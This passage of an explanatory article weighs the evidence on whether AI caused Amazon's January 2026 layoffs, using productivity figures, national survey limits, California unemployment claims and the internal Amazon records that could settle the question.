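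Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, also sees evidence of AI's effect in the productivity figures. In February, he pointed out that revised data showed the economy adding 181,000 jobs while output grew strongly, and he estimated that productivity had risen 2.7% in 2025, Fortune reported. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". One good year isn't enough to establish that AI raised productivity, because productivity also rises when companies cut staff for other reasons and the remaining employees work harder. Some employees who stayed at Amazon complained that they had to work harder.

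### How one company disappears in national data

The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. If all 16,000 of Amazon's January cuts had been in the country, they would have been 0.01% of the total. Irwin and Brown put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, and the cuts would have been 0.05% of that.

The Yale Budget Lab uses data from a monthly government survey of households. A survey that reached 60,000 workers would include about six of the 16,000 people Amazon laid off, so the Lab would have found the same stability whether AI had replaced all of them or none.

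Routine corrections to the government's employment figures are larger than Amazon's entire January round of layoffs. Gould (2026) noted in *A weakening labor market* that the government, in its report on November 2026, lowered its earlier job counts by 57,000 for September and 21,000 for October. The September correction alone is more than three times the size of Amazon's cut.

A hundred rounds of layoffs the size of Amazon's would remove 1.6 million jobs, or 5% of white-collar employment, which would be hard to miss in national data. The stability of that data in early 2026 is therefore decent evidence that few large companies had replaced staff with AI on that scale, and this makes it somewhat less likely that Amazon had. But Amazon would plausibly be among the first to do so, because it builds AI tools, employs many programmers and pushed its staff to use AI.

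### What company data would add

State records bring the evidence closer to individual employers. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) work with the state's employment department to follow AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Claims give a fuller picture of who has lost work than a small survey does. But a claim records only that a programmer lost a job, not whether software took over the work.

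Amazon's own records could come much closer to answering that. Headcounts by team and job title, before and after the layoffs, would show whether the company cut jobs exposed to AI at a higher rate than others, which its notices to state governments can't show. Records of completed work would show whether a smaller team kept up its output, and hiring records would show whether Amazon later refilled the jobs under other titles.

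The most informative test would apply Chen and Stratton's method within Amazon. Some teams presumably adopted Kiro months before others doing similar work. If the early teams maintained their output and lost a larger share of their staff in January than the late ones, that would be good evidence that AI had reduced the need for staff. If the shares were the same, Kiro probably had little to do with the layoffs. Amazon already tracks AI use by team, but the figures would need checking because some employees have admitted to inflating theirs.

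The comparison would miss layoffs made in anticipation of AI or to fund it, because the teams cut for those reasons might not have used AI. To detect these layoffs, a researcher would need the budget targets that directors received and the reasons they recorded for choosing each team.
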